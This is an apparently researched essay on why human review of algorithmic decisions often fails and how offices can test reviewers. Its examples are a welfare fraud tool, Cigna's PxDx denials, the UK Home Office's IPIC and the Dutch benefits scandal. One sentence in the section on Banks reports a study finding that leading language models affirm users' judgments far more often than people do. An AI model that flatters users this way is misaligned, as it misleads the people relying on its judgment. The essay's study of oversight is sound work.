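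People also search less thoroughly for things they rarely find, such as the mistakes of an accurate tool. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

This can explain Marek's case even though three-quarters of his office's flags are wrong, because he doesn't know they are. If he confirms all 650 flags and only one in twenty of the 490 honest parents appeals, he hears of about 25 mistakes, and the tool looks 96 per cent accurate to him.

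### Caseload

Suppose the office has two reviewers, each working 35 hours a week, and wants the 650 flags cleared within the week. The reviewers would have about six and a half minutes for each flag. If a proper assessment of whether to suspend a payment takes 45 minutes, rather than the half hour assumed earlier, reviewing all 650 would take about 488 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's work.

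The two reviewers could assess around 80 claims properly if they gave each of the other 570 one minute. They could also divide their time evenly and assess none of the claims properly. Or they could take seven weeks, which would be ruinous for the last parent in the queue if the software had already stopped his payments, but harmless if they continued. Even diligent, sceptical reviewers would face these choices. Whoever set the threshold at 80 and the number of reviewers at two decided how much thought each parent's claim would get, probably without seeing this as a decision about rights.

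### Unequal effort

Agreeing with a tool usually takes one click. If the office requires a ten-minute note for every dismissal, writing notes on all 490 wrong flags would take nearly 82 hours, more time than the two reviewers have in total.

The British Home Office seems to have built this imbalance into a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies predefined rules to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and a backlog from accepting recommendations because it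 is easier.

According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal and the denial of services. A second tool helps officials review every three months whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Officials can accept or reject its recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or switch to a device that isn't fitted to the body, but they have no broader discretion. The tool also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person wears the tag.

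The Home Office has refused to reveal which actions IPIC recommends, because it believes migrants would submit false information to get favourable decisions. In November 2024 the ICO, which enforces both freedom of information and data protection law, ruled that the Home Office could withhold the passages it had blacked out. Privacy International calls the Home Office's argument illogical, because a list of possible recommendations doesn't reveal how the tool chooses among them. That is a fair objection to withholding the list, but the Home Office has a stronger case for keeping secret the rules for choosing among them.

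In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so inadequate that the Home Office may in some cases be taking solely automated decisions. The evidence for this is incomplete because manuals and training guides show how the Home Office designed the review, but not how often caseworkers accept a recommendation or how long they spend on it.

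Asking officials to explain why they depart from a tool's recommendation is also reasonable. Most of the bail judges discussed earlier made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, and a supervisor can check a written reason. But accepting a recommendation without explanation can do just as much harm, particularly when it puts someone in detention.

### Blame

A reviewer who confirms a wrong flag shares the blame with the tool, its supplier and the manager who bought it. If she dismisses a correct flag, the record shows that the office had a warning and she personally ignored it.

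Suppose she expects a missed fraud to cause her ten times as much trouble as a wrong suspension. She knows the chance of fraud is one in four. Dismissing the flag then brings her expected trouble of 2.5 (1/4 × 10), while confirming it brings 0.75 (3/4 × 1). She protects herself by suspending the payment even though she believes the parent is probably honest. She would be safer dismissing the flag only if the chance of fraud fell below one in eleven. The letter from the refuge, which lowers the chance to about 3 per cent, would be enough, but she would have to find it first.

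This reviewer has no automation bias at all. Training her to distrust the tool would achieve nothing, because she distrusts it already.

The risk of blame pushes reviewers towards whichever mistake is easier to defend, which doesn't always mean agreeing with the tool. This may be why the call workers in Allegheny County were good at catching scores that were too low.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can disagree with a tool only if she has some idea of the right answer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced an AI system for detecting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did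 not assign patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

In the welfare office, the loss could be harder to see. A reviewer who joined after the tool was installed has only read the bank statements in flagged files. She doesn't know how many ordinary parents receive three cash deposits, so she associates cash deposits with suspicious files.

### Cigna's batches

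In 2023 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum described a system at the health insurer Cigna in which several of these pressures seem to have been present. The system, which Cigna calls PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a patient's treatment with the code for the diagnosis. If the pair is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial.

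Internal Cigna documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing any patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Each medical director received a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

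The system's savings depended on its speed. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and its officials expected this to produce 17,800 more denials and save about 2.4 million dollars a year, or roughly 135 dollars per denial. A genuine review would have cost more than that, so Cigna could save this money only if nobody read the files, whereas Marek's office might at least want him to read them.

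Cigna disputes the story. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In a longer reply, Cigna said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, always after the patient had received treatment, and paid 94 per cent of the claims automatically. It added that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, most patients faced no extra cost, and medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that, according to Cigna, physicians reviewed each mismatch individually, receiving no more than 50 at a time. A batch of 50 takes one minute at 1.2 seconds a claim.

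If Cigna's description is accurate, PxDx is not AI in the usual sense, because it looks up a pair of codes on a list that people wrote and doesn't learn from data. Cigna's denial that it is an algorithm is harder to accept, since most people would call a fixed procedure for sorting claims an algorithm. PxDx does count as an AI tool in the broad sense used here, because its output informs a decision about a person and a doctor who never opens the file can't tell whether that output is wrong, however simple the software is.

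The case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, suggests that a claim can need a doctor's judgment even when the only problem is a code missing from a list. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had revealed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

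Patients sued Cigna in California. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that a doctor who used PxDx satisfied that promise. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. The court was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so it assumed the patients' allegations were true and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors had done.

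The judge let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna, a parallel class action in Connecticut, and a trial date of 30 November 2027.

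### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax office used from 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model learned from earlier cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand, but received no information about why they had scored high. The official could look for irregularities in the file, but couldn't discover that the applicant's nationality had helped raise the score. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

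The model was only part of what went wrong. Officials also treated groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childminding agency, and stopped their benefits before examining individual cases. The tax office then read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received 10,000 euros and lacked a receipt for 300 would have to repay all 10,000.

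That reading left out the balancing step. Even a reviewer with a whole day for the file, full knowledge of the model and no fear of her manager would have had to reclaim everything under the office's rule if she found that 300 euros were missing. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax office could consider whether repayment was proportionate. The statute had evidently allowed some balancing for years while officials told parents that it didn't.

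A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the treatment of the parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Palmiotto recounts. Many people therefore share the blame, and better checking of the algorithm's flags would have spared only the families whose papers were in perfect order.

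### Who pays

The affected person is harmed first, and loses more than the money. The parent may lose the protection against solely automated decisions if a human appears to have decided his case, and the evidence he would need to regain it is in the office's computers. He may also give up sooner, because a letter signed by an official or a doctor suggests that somebody qualified has considered his circumstances and decided against him. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. If that estimate held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 went unchallenged, and nobody learned how many of them an independent doctor would have reversed.

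The California case shows how hard it is to contest a process one can't see. Three plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna's evidence indicated that the system had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence to rebut it. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, said he had learned of PxDx from a news article in 2023. But his complaint mentioned a 2016 denial letter that referred to the system, so the court ruled he was too late to claim his benefits. Cigna denies sending him that letter. His claim for breach of fiduciary duty survived only because its time limit depends on what he actually knew.

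The reviewer takes the blame if the decision becomes a scandal. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator is blamed for events over which she had little control. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots did not understand in time what the aircraft was doing. The legal scholar Melanie Fink applies the term "liability sponge", which Crootof and colleagues had already used, to people charged with overseeing AI, who can bear legal responsibility as well as moral blame.

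In the Cigna story, ProPublica named medical directors who had each denied tens of thousands of claims. They share some of the responsibility, because they signed the letters and had professional duties as doctors. But executives had designed the system, and one of them said the legal department had approved it. When a bad decision is one of thousands and the person it harmed gives up, though, it is more likely that nobody, including the reviewer, is blamed.

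The deployer gains a reputation for caution. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. The term means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its weaknesses. The paper cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, so the improvement implied by the phrase often doesn't occur. It also quotes the scholar Ben Green's warning that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms.

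Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to add a human reviewer in name only, though they overstate it by suggesting that people then lose all data protection. They don't measure how common this humanwashing is. A court can check whether the human involvement is real, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber, but only if somebody sues.

### Does personal responsibility keep officials careful?

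People who defend requiring a signature reply that a person who must put her name to a decision, and can lose her job or licence over it, will read the file. Without that responsibility, they argue, she has less reason to care. They think the threat of blame is useful, even if the blame sometimes falls on the wrong person.

An experiment offers them some support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people without pilot training use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants made fewer mistakes from trusting the aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. According to ProPublica, Cigna's monthly spreadsheets counted cases cleared, which is much closer to accountability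 for speed than for accuracy.

The reply is convincing when the reviewer has the time and power to get the decision right, when her mistakes are discovered, and when she faces consequences as serious for wrongly agreeing with the tool as for wrongly overriding it. A surgeon who checks an AI system's reading of a scan before operating may meet all these conditions. She has one patient in front of her, she can refuse to operate, and she will probably find out if the reading was wrong.

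Marek's office fails on every count, and making him more afraid of mistakes would not fix it. Suppose the head of department announces that a wrong suspension will count against him as much as a missed fraud, but still gives him six and a half minutes per flag. If he learns that three in four flags are wrong, his safest course is to dismiss all 650. The 490 honest families would keep their income, but the 160 fraudulent claims would also go through, and he would have no more reason to open a file than before.

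## What makes review work, and how can that be tested?

An office that wants Marek to open files can change what he sees on his screen and when. The simplest change is to hide the tool's recommendation until he has recorded his own view. If he writes "keep paying, ask about the deposits" before learning that the tool recommends suspension, he at least has something to compare the recommendation with.

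### Deciding first, and waiting

Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well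 they picked the ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose correctly | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Forcing design | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | – | 49% | – |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people who had never seen the AI still did much better. Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference. Participants picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with them and 56 per cent without them, compared with 42 per cent with no AI at all. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) explains that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. Because the AI was right three times in four, the gains and losses roughly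 cancelled out. The welfare office's tool is wrong three times in four, so the gains there would outweigh the losses.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. The participants who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong, which suggests that an office shouldn't choose a screen by asking staff which one they like.

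Deciding whether to replace rice with cauliflower is also very different from deciding about someone's liberty. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people an office most needs to reach. Studies of doctors working without AI also have mixed results. According to the *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases after training in cognitive errors and how to counter them, but training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

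A 30-second wait on all 650 flags would take less than five and a half hours in total, so it is worth trying even though the evidence is mixed. But Marek could wait 30 seconds without thinking about the claim. Recording a decision first requires more of him, but it is harder to arrange in a welfare office than in the meal experiment. He sees a claim only because the tool has flagged it, so he knows the tool's result before he opens the file. The office could mix in claims that the tool did not flag, but an equal mix would require another 650, and officials would then read the bank statements of 650 people whom nobody suspects. A less intrusive compromise is to hide the score, the grounds and the recommendation until he has written down his own assessment of the records.

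In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) identifies another weakness of forcing designs. They make people think about the machine's recommendation but don't help them consider the alternatives. Miller instead proposes software that helps people test hypotheses. In the welfare office, such software might list the evidence in the parent's file for undeclared income and the evidence for a loan or a gift, and leave the reviewer to judge between them.

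### Explanations

Explanations of a tool's output can make reviewers' decisions worse, even though they are meant to help reviewers see when the tool has flagged a claim for a bad reason. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, which gave them a reason to believe the recommendation but no means of refuting it.

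According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and a good explanation reduces that effort.

For the parent's reviewer, "three cash deposits do not match declared income" is a poor explanation if she has to search 40 pages of statements for the deposits. If a click takes her to them, she can confirm in seconds that they exist. But an explanation can only make it easier to check the information the tool used. She would confirm that the deposits exist and that a second adult is on the register, and might feel surer of the flag. The refuge letter, which explains the registration, isn't among the tool's reasons.

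Practice does not necessarily help either. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine while the AI Act was still a proposal, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though the algorithm was explained to them and they used it over several rounds.

### Warnings and written reasons

Many offices rely on telling people to be careful. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two ways of doing this. They asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to act as personnel officers and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, the researchers had planted three errors in the ratings. Two applicants were rated too high, and one was rated too low because the software did not recognise that applicant's degree. Participants could find the errors only by clicking through to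 the detailed pages.

The experiment combined three kinds of instructions with two kinds of display. One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Within each group, half saw a single matching score for each applicant and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

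In the first task, people whom the researchers had warned about errors opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. They picked 4.4 of the five right applicants, against 4.1 in the basic group, a difference that chance could explain, and they did no better than that group in the second task. Yet they rated their own decisions significantly higher. A warning that raises confidence but not accuracy could do harm in an office, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague.

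The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the quality of the choices. The display made no difference to quality either. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the other groups may also have felt responsible. The task was also easy, with average scores above four out of five in every group, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that such reminders are useless, but it gives an office no reason to rely on a paragraph about Article 22 at the top of the screen. People who checked more chose better, but this may be because conscientious people tend to do both.

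The responsibility group expected to explain their choices but never had to, so the experiment provides little evidence about written reasons. The argument for requiring them is that if reviewers must give reasons only when they override the tool, agreeing with it is easier. Requiring a ten-minute note on every flag would remove this imbalance, but would take 108 hours, more than the two reviewers have in a week and a half. The office could instead require a note for every decision that harms the claimant. If it suspends 100 payments, the notes would take about 17 hours.

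The note's required content also matters. A note that says "The deposits are unexplained" repeats the tool's output. The office could instead ask the reviewer to name the strongest fact in the parent's favour, with its page number, and explain why it does not outweigh the case for suspension. Marek would have to open the file to write this note, but Dana could write it and still suspend every payment.

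### The presumption of automation

Since no change to the screen reliably makes people think, the organisation around the reviewer matters more. The 2025 EDPS paper reaches this conclusion by examining twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. The table lists four of them, with the paper's example cases.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The people who oversee a tool can change its results | In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied it. |
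| They know what to do | Police and judges in the Basque Country reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence. |
| They intend to protect the people affected | Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff sent welfare recipients debt notices without proper review, because their targets rewarded the number of notices. |
| They can make up for a tool's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it. |

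The cases show how oversight can fail, though not how often it does. Still, they justify the EDPS's most practical idea, a presumption of automation. Where reviewers rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation should treat the tool as if it were deciding by itself and arrange its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as design advice, not as an interpretation of the law. In Marek's office, the head of department could no longer treat 650 signed letters as proof of 650 human decisions. She would have to assume that the tool had made the decisions until she had further evidence that a person had. The EDPS does not say how much reliance counts as heavy, and Ilse's record would trigger the presumption as surely as Marek's. That is acceptable as long as Ilse can rebut it, which requires a test of her work.

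The EDPS also recommends measures that an office could adopt right away. Training should include real examples of the tool's failures, because research suggests that experiencing failures reduces automation bias. For important decisions, two people should assess the file without knowing each other's view. If there are too many cases for that, officials can check a sample, but the EDPS warns that sampling finds mistakes only after they have caused harm and does not help people whose files are not sampled. It therefore recommends larger samples when the risk is high or the tool's output is uncertain.

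### Judging the tool before anyone uses it

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that measures of this kind take the wrong approach. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills, and found two flaws. First, the policies give people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably. Second, the promise that a human will catch mistakes makes it easier for governments to adopt bad tools and for agencies and suppliers to shift the blame to junior staff.

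Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits this kind of decision, and present evidence that its planned oversight works and that people decide better with the tool than without it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. The proposal would rule out any algorithm that violates fundamental rights, regardless of oversight. It requires much more than the AI Act's impact assessment, which an office can complete without asking whether to abandon the tool.

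Green's reading of the evidence is slightly too bleak. Call workers in Allegheny County resisted scores distorted by a fault, and a minority of bail judges improved on their algorithm. But his proposal does not depend on people always failing. If oversight works only sometimes, an agency has all the more reason to find out whether it works with its own staff before relying on them.

A chapter in *Money, Power, and AI* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) takes the stricter view that supervision cannot repair an unfit tool. It discusses the *Loomis* judgment, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court trusted judges to correct for the weaknesses of a risk score. The chapter argues that officials should follow a tool without adjusting its predictions if it predicts at least as well as people do and distributes its errors fairly, and should not use it if it predicts worse. Researchers can find out which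 is true without seeing the code, by running the tool on known cases and counting its errors.

When a tool predicts what a person will do, the chapter adds a moral condition that the prediction must rest only on the person's own past actions, and that the person must have had a fair chance to know those actions could have this consequence. Researchers can test this by changing one input at a time and checking whether the score changes. If a sentencing tool raises a defendant's risk score because his parents separated, a judge should disregard the score entirely.

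The welfare tool doesn't fully fit this scheme because it estimates what the parent has already done. But part of his score is still objectionable under the moral condition because it comes from his sister's decision to register at his address. The argument is weakest in offering only a choice between following a tool and discarding it. A tool that is worse than people on average can still detect things they miss, and the Allegheny workers' resistance to faulty scores is evidence that people can sometimes correct for a tool's flaws case by case. The argument is strongest where people can't do that, as with a bias that shows up only across thousands of decisions.

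The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes a legal requirement for providers of high-risk tools to run randomised controlled trials, in which some people work with the tool and others without it, to test whether reviewers use good advice and reject bad advice. It also proposes that nobody should use a tool in its existing form if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent. The Act as adopted does not require such trials. A provider's trial would also be incomplete, because the result depends on the office where the tool is used. A tool that passed with reviewers who had 45 minutes per file might fail in an office that allows six and a half minutes.

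### Distrust and relationships

The legal scholar Johann Laux says that reviewers, managers and auditors may all be careless, biased or self-interested, and that institutions should plan for this, as democracies do by limiting terms of office and separating powers. He calls this institutionalised distrust. The EDPS sets out his six principles: organisations justify their use of a tool in detailed reports; overseers serve limited terms; several people or bodies decide together; each body has a narrow mandate; people can challenge the oversight in court; and organisations disclose how their oversight works, including whether it is merely symbolic and how it performed in tests.

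These principles would have exposed Marek's office early by requiring it to publish test results, which it doesn't have. But the EDPS cautions that institutionalised distrust may fail in an organisation whose unwritten norms are biased, because a second official trained in the same fraud unit may distrust the same parents. Laux describes the principles only as a scaffolding for trustworthy oversight, not a guarantee of it.

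Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, looks for good oversight in how people work together. She argues that expertise develops through dealings with colleagues, the people who build the tool and those whom the decisions affect, rather than belonging to the reviewer alone. A tool can weaken these dealings. A reviewer who would once have asked a colleague about three odd deposits may not do so if the screen already shows a score of 87. Chatbots could worsen the problem. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did.

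Banks presents a theory rather than an experiment, so we can't infer from it how many wrong suspensions a weekly case discussion would prevent. The office can follow both Banks and Laux if it rotates the auditors every two years and keeps the reviewers in their jobs long enough to build lasting relationships. A reviewer who knows someone on the data team can call to say that the tool has no way to record people who use a relative's postal address, and the next parent in that situation may not be flagged.

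### Cost, delay and lost benefits

All these remedies take time. Reviewing 100 proposed suspensions at 45 minutes each takes 75 hours, and a second independent reviewer doubles that. If a city can use the tool only by leaving the files unread, the people whose payments stop bear the consequences of less careful decisions, even if the city bought the tool to save staff time.

A better objection is that the office loses money while it deliberates. Suppose every flagged claim is worth 1,100 euros a month. If the office keeps paying all 650 claimants for a month while it investigates, at most 176,000 euros go to the 160 who commit fraud, and it can recover some of that later. If it suspends everyone at once, it withholds 539,000 euros from the 490 who are honest. Waiting is clearly better here, but it would not be if the tool's flags were nearly always right.

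Green acknowledges that algorithms can make more accurate, fair and consistent predictions than officials, so an approval procedure can also delay or block the benefits of a better tool. If a replacement would wrongly flag 100 honest claimants instead of 490, each run of the old tool while the city debates puts 390 people under suspicion unnecessarily. In the meal experiment, too, people did better overall with the AI than without it. An office should therefore hold its present tool, or officials who work unaided, to the same standard of evidence as a new tool. Otherwise it protects its current practice whether or not that practice is better.

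### Planting wrong flags

Airport security regularly tests whether screeners can spot rare threats. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, and immediately tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for keeping reviewers alert. Kupfer and colleagues likewise suggest programming deliberate errors into a tool and pointing out the ones that people miss.

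The welfare office could adapt the idea by taking 50 closed cases in which the tool flagged someone and a full investigation later proved the person honest. It would change the names and other identifying details and add the files to a reviewer's queue over several months. The reviewer would know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests.

The test must not harm anyone. The payment system has to block every order that concerns a planted file, so that no letter goes out and no account is affected. The office also has to allow for the reviewer's time, since 50 files at 45 minutes each take nearly 38 hours, and real parents shouldn't wait longer because of them. If she misses a planted error, she should learn about it the same day, as an airport screener does. If the office dismissed her over a single bad result, her colleagues would learn to reject every flag.

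Suppose she catches 30 of the 50. Her detection rate is 60 per cent (30 ÷ 50), but another 50 files might have given a different result. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.07. Roughly two standard errors on either side of 60 per cent give a range of 46 to 74 per cent. The Wilson interval, a slightly better method for small samples, gives 46 to 72 per cent. The office can therefore rule out that she misses nearly everything, but she might still miss half.

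The interval also makes it hard to compare reviewers. A colleague who catches 35 of 50 has a rate of 70 per cent, with an interval from about 56 to 81, so the two reviewers may be equally good. Measuring one reviewer's rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 planted files, which is impractical. But the office can pool the results of all its reviewers to learn how well it detects wrong flags as a whole, which is what Green's written justification would require.

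The rate depends on which errors the office plants. Suppose 25 of the files contain an obvious error, such as another person's bank statement, and 25 contain an error that can be found only by reading a letter near the end. If the reviewer catches 24 of the obvious errors and 6 of the others, her total is still 30, but she has found 96 per cent of the obvious errors and 24 per cent of the kind in the parent's case.

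The office must also plant correct flags, because a reviewer who dismisses every flag would catch all 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who dismisses 30 wrong flags and 30 correct ones is guessing. Neither Marek nor Dana would catch any of the wrong flags, and Dana's written reasons had hidden the problem from everyone who read them.

### Testing the weighing

A reviewer could catch all 50 errors and still be bad at balancing, because planted errors do not test what she does when a flag is right but a suspension would be excessive. An investigation can establish who lives in a flat, but it cannot establish in the same way whether a suspension is excessive, so a test of balancing needs a different standard of comparison.

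One way to test review is to have other reviewers decide the same cases blind. The office draws 60 decided files at random, removes the tool's output and the decision, and gives each file to two other reviewers, who decide separately. Suppose these two agree with each other in 48 of the 60 cases, or 80 per cent. The original decisions agree with theirs in only about 36, and in nearly all the cases where they differ, the original reviewer suspended a payment that the others would have continued. The two blind reviewers' disagreements show how far reasonable people differ on such files. The original decisions differ from theirs more often than that, which suggests that something else affected those decisions, perhaps the tool's output or the time pressure on the day. To isolate the effect of the output, the office would have to choose at random who sees it and keep everything else the same.

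Agreement between reviewers proves little on its own, because two people who each suspend nine payments in ten without reading anything will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. They may also agree because they share a bias. The office should therefore have the blind reviewers discuss the files on which they differ. If they conclude that a suspension was wrong, the office has to reopen the real case as well as record the error.

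Paired cases test the weighing more directly, because the office can observe whether changing a fact changes the decision. The office writes two files that are identical except for one relevant fact. In both, the flag is correct and the parent has 90 euros of undeclared wages. In one, he has 6,000 euros in savings, and in the other he can't pay the rent. The office assigns the two versions to different reviewers at random, or gives both to the same reviewer some weeks apart, among other files. If reviewers suspend the payment equally often in both versions, the family's hardship has made no difference to their decisions.

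The pairs need to be chosen carefully. In a case of large and proven fraud, a reviewer could reasonably suspend both parents, so identical decisions would not show that she ignored the savings. People with authority over the policy should agree beforehand on which fact ought to matter, in which cases, and why. The office can also vary a fact that ought not to matter, such as the parent's nationality. If the reviewer then decides the two versions differently, the test has revealed a fault. These tests can show that a reviewer responds to hardship and not to nationality, which an override rate cannot, although she may behave differently at the end of the day with 30 files left.

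### The affected person's part

The parent knows who the second adult is, but the reviewer doesn't and can't find out from the tool. Asking him takes less effort than any test. He can answer only if the office tells him it has a question, and Green lists the lack of notice, and of any real chance to inspect and challenge a decision, among the dangers of automated decision-making. A useful notice reaches him before the payment stops. It identifies the registration and the three deposits, states that a tool picked them out, and includes a telephone number as well as an address. His rent is due in six days, so if he has ten days to reply, the office has to keep paying in the meantime.

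If the office suspends the payment anyway, he needs reasons that respond to what he said. From "The letter does not show that your sister lives elsewhere", he would know to ask the refuge for a better letter, or to explain why it can't disclose her address, which he would not learn from "Your explanation was insufficient".

His appeal should go to someone who has not seen the score or the first decision. She needs the records, his answers and the question in dispute, and she should write down her conclusion before she reads the earlier decision. Otherwise the 87 and her colleague's signature will influence her, and the appeal will not be an independent check. She also needs the power to restore the payment that day. None of this helps people who do not appeal, so the office cannot treat a low number of appeals as a sign that its decisions are sound. It still has to check a sample of their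 files.

The EDPS recommends that organisations use complaints and appeals to correct the tool and the way people work with it, and tell the people who complained what changed. If the parent wins, the result should go to the reviewer who suspended his payment and to the data team, which can add a field for postal addresses.
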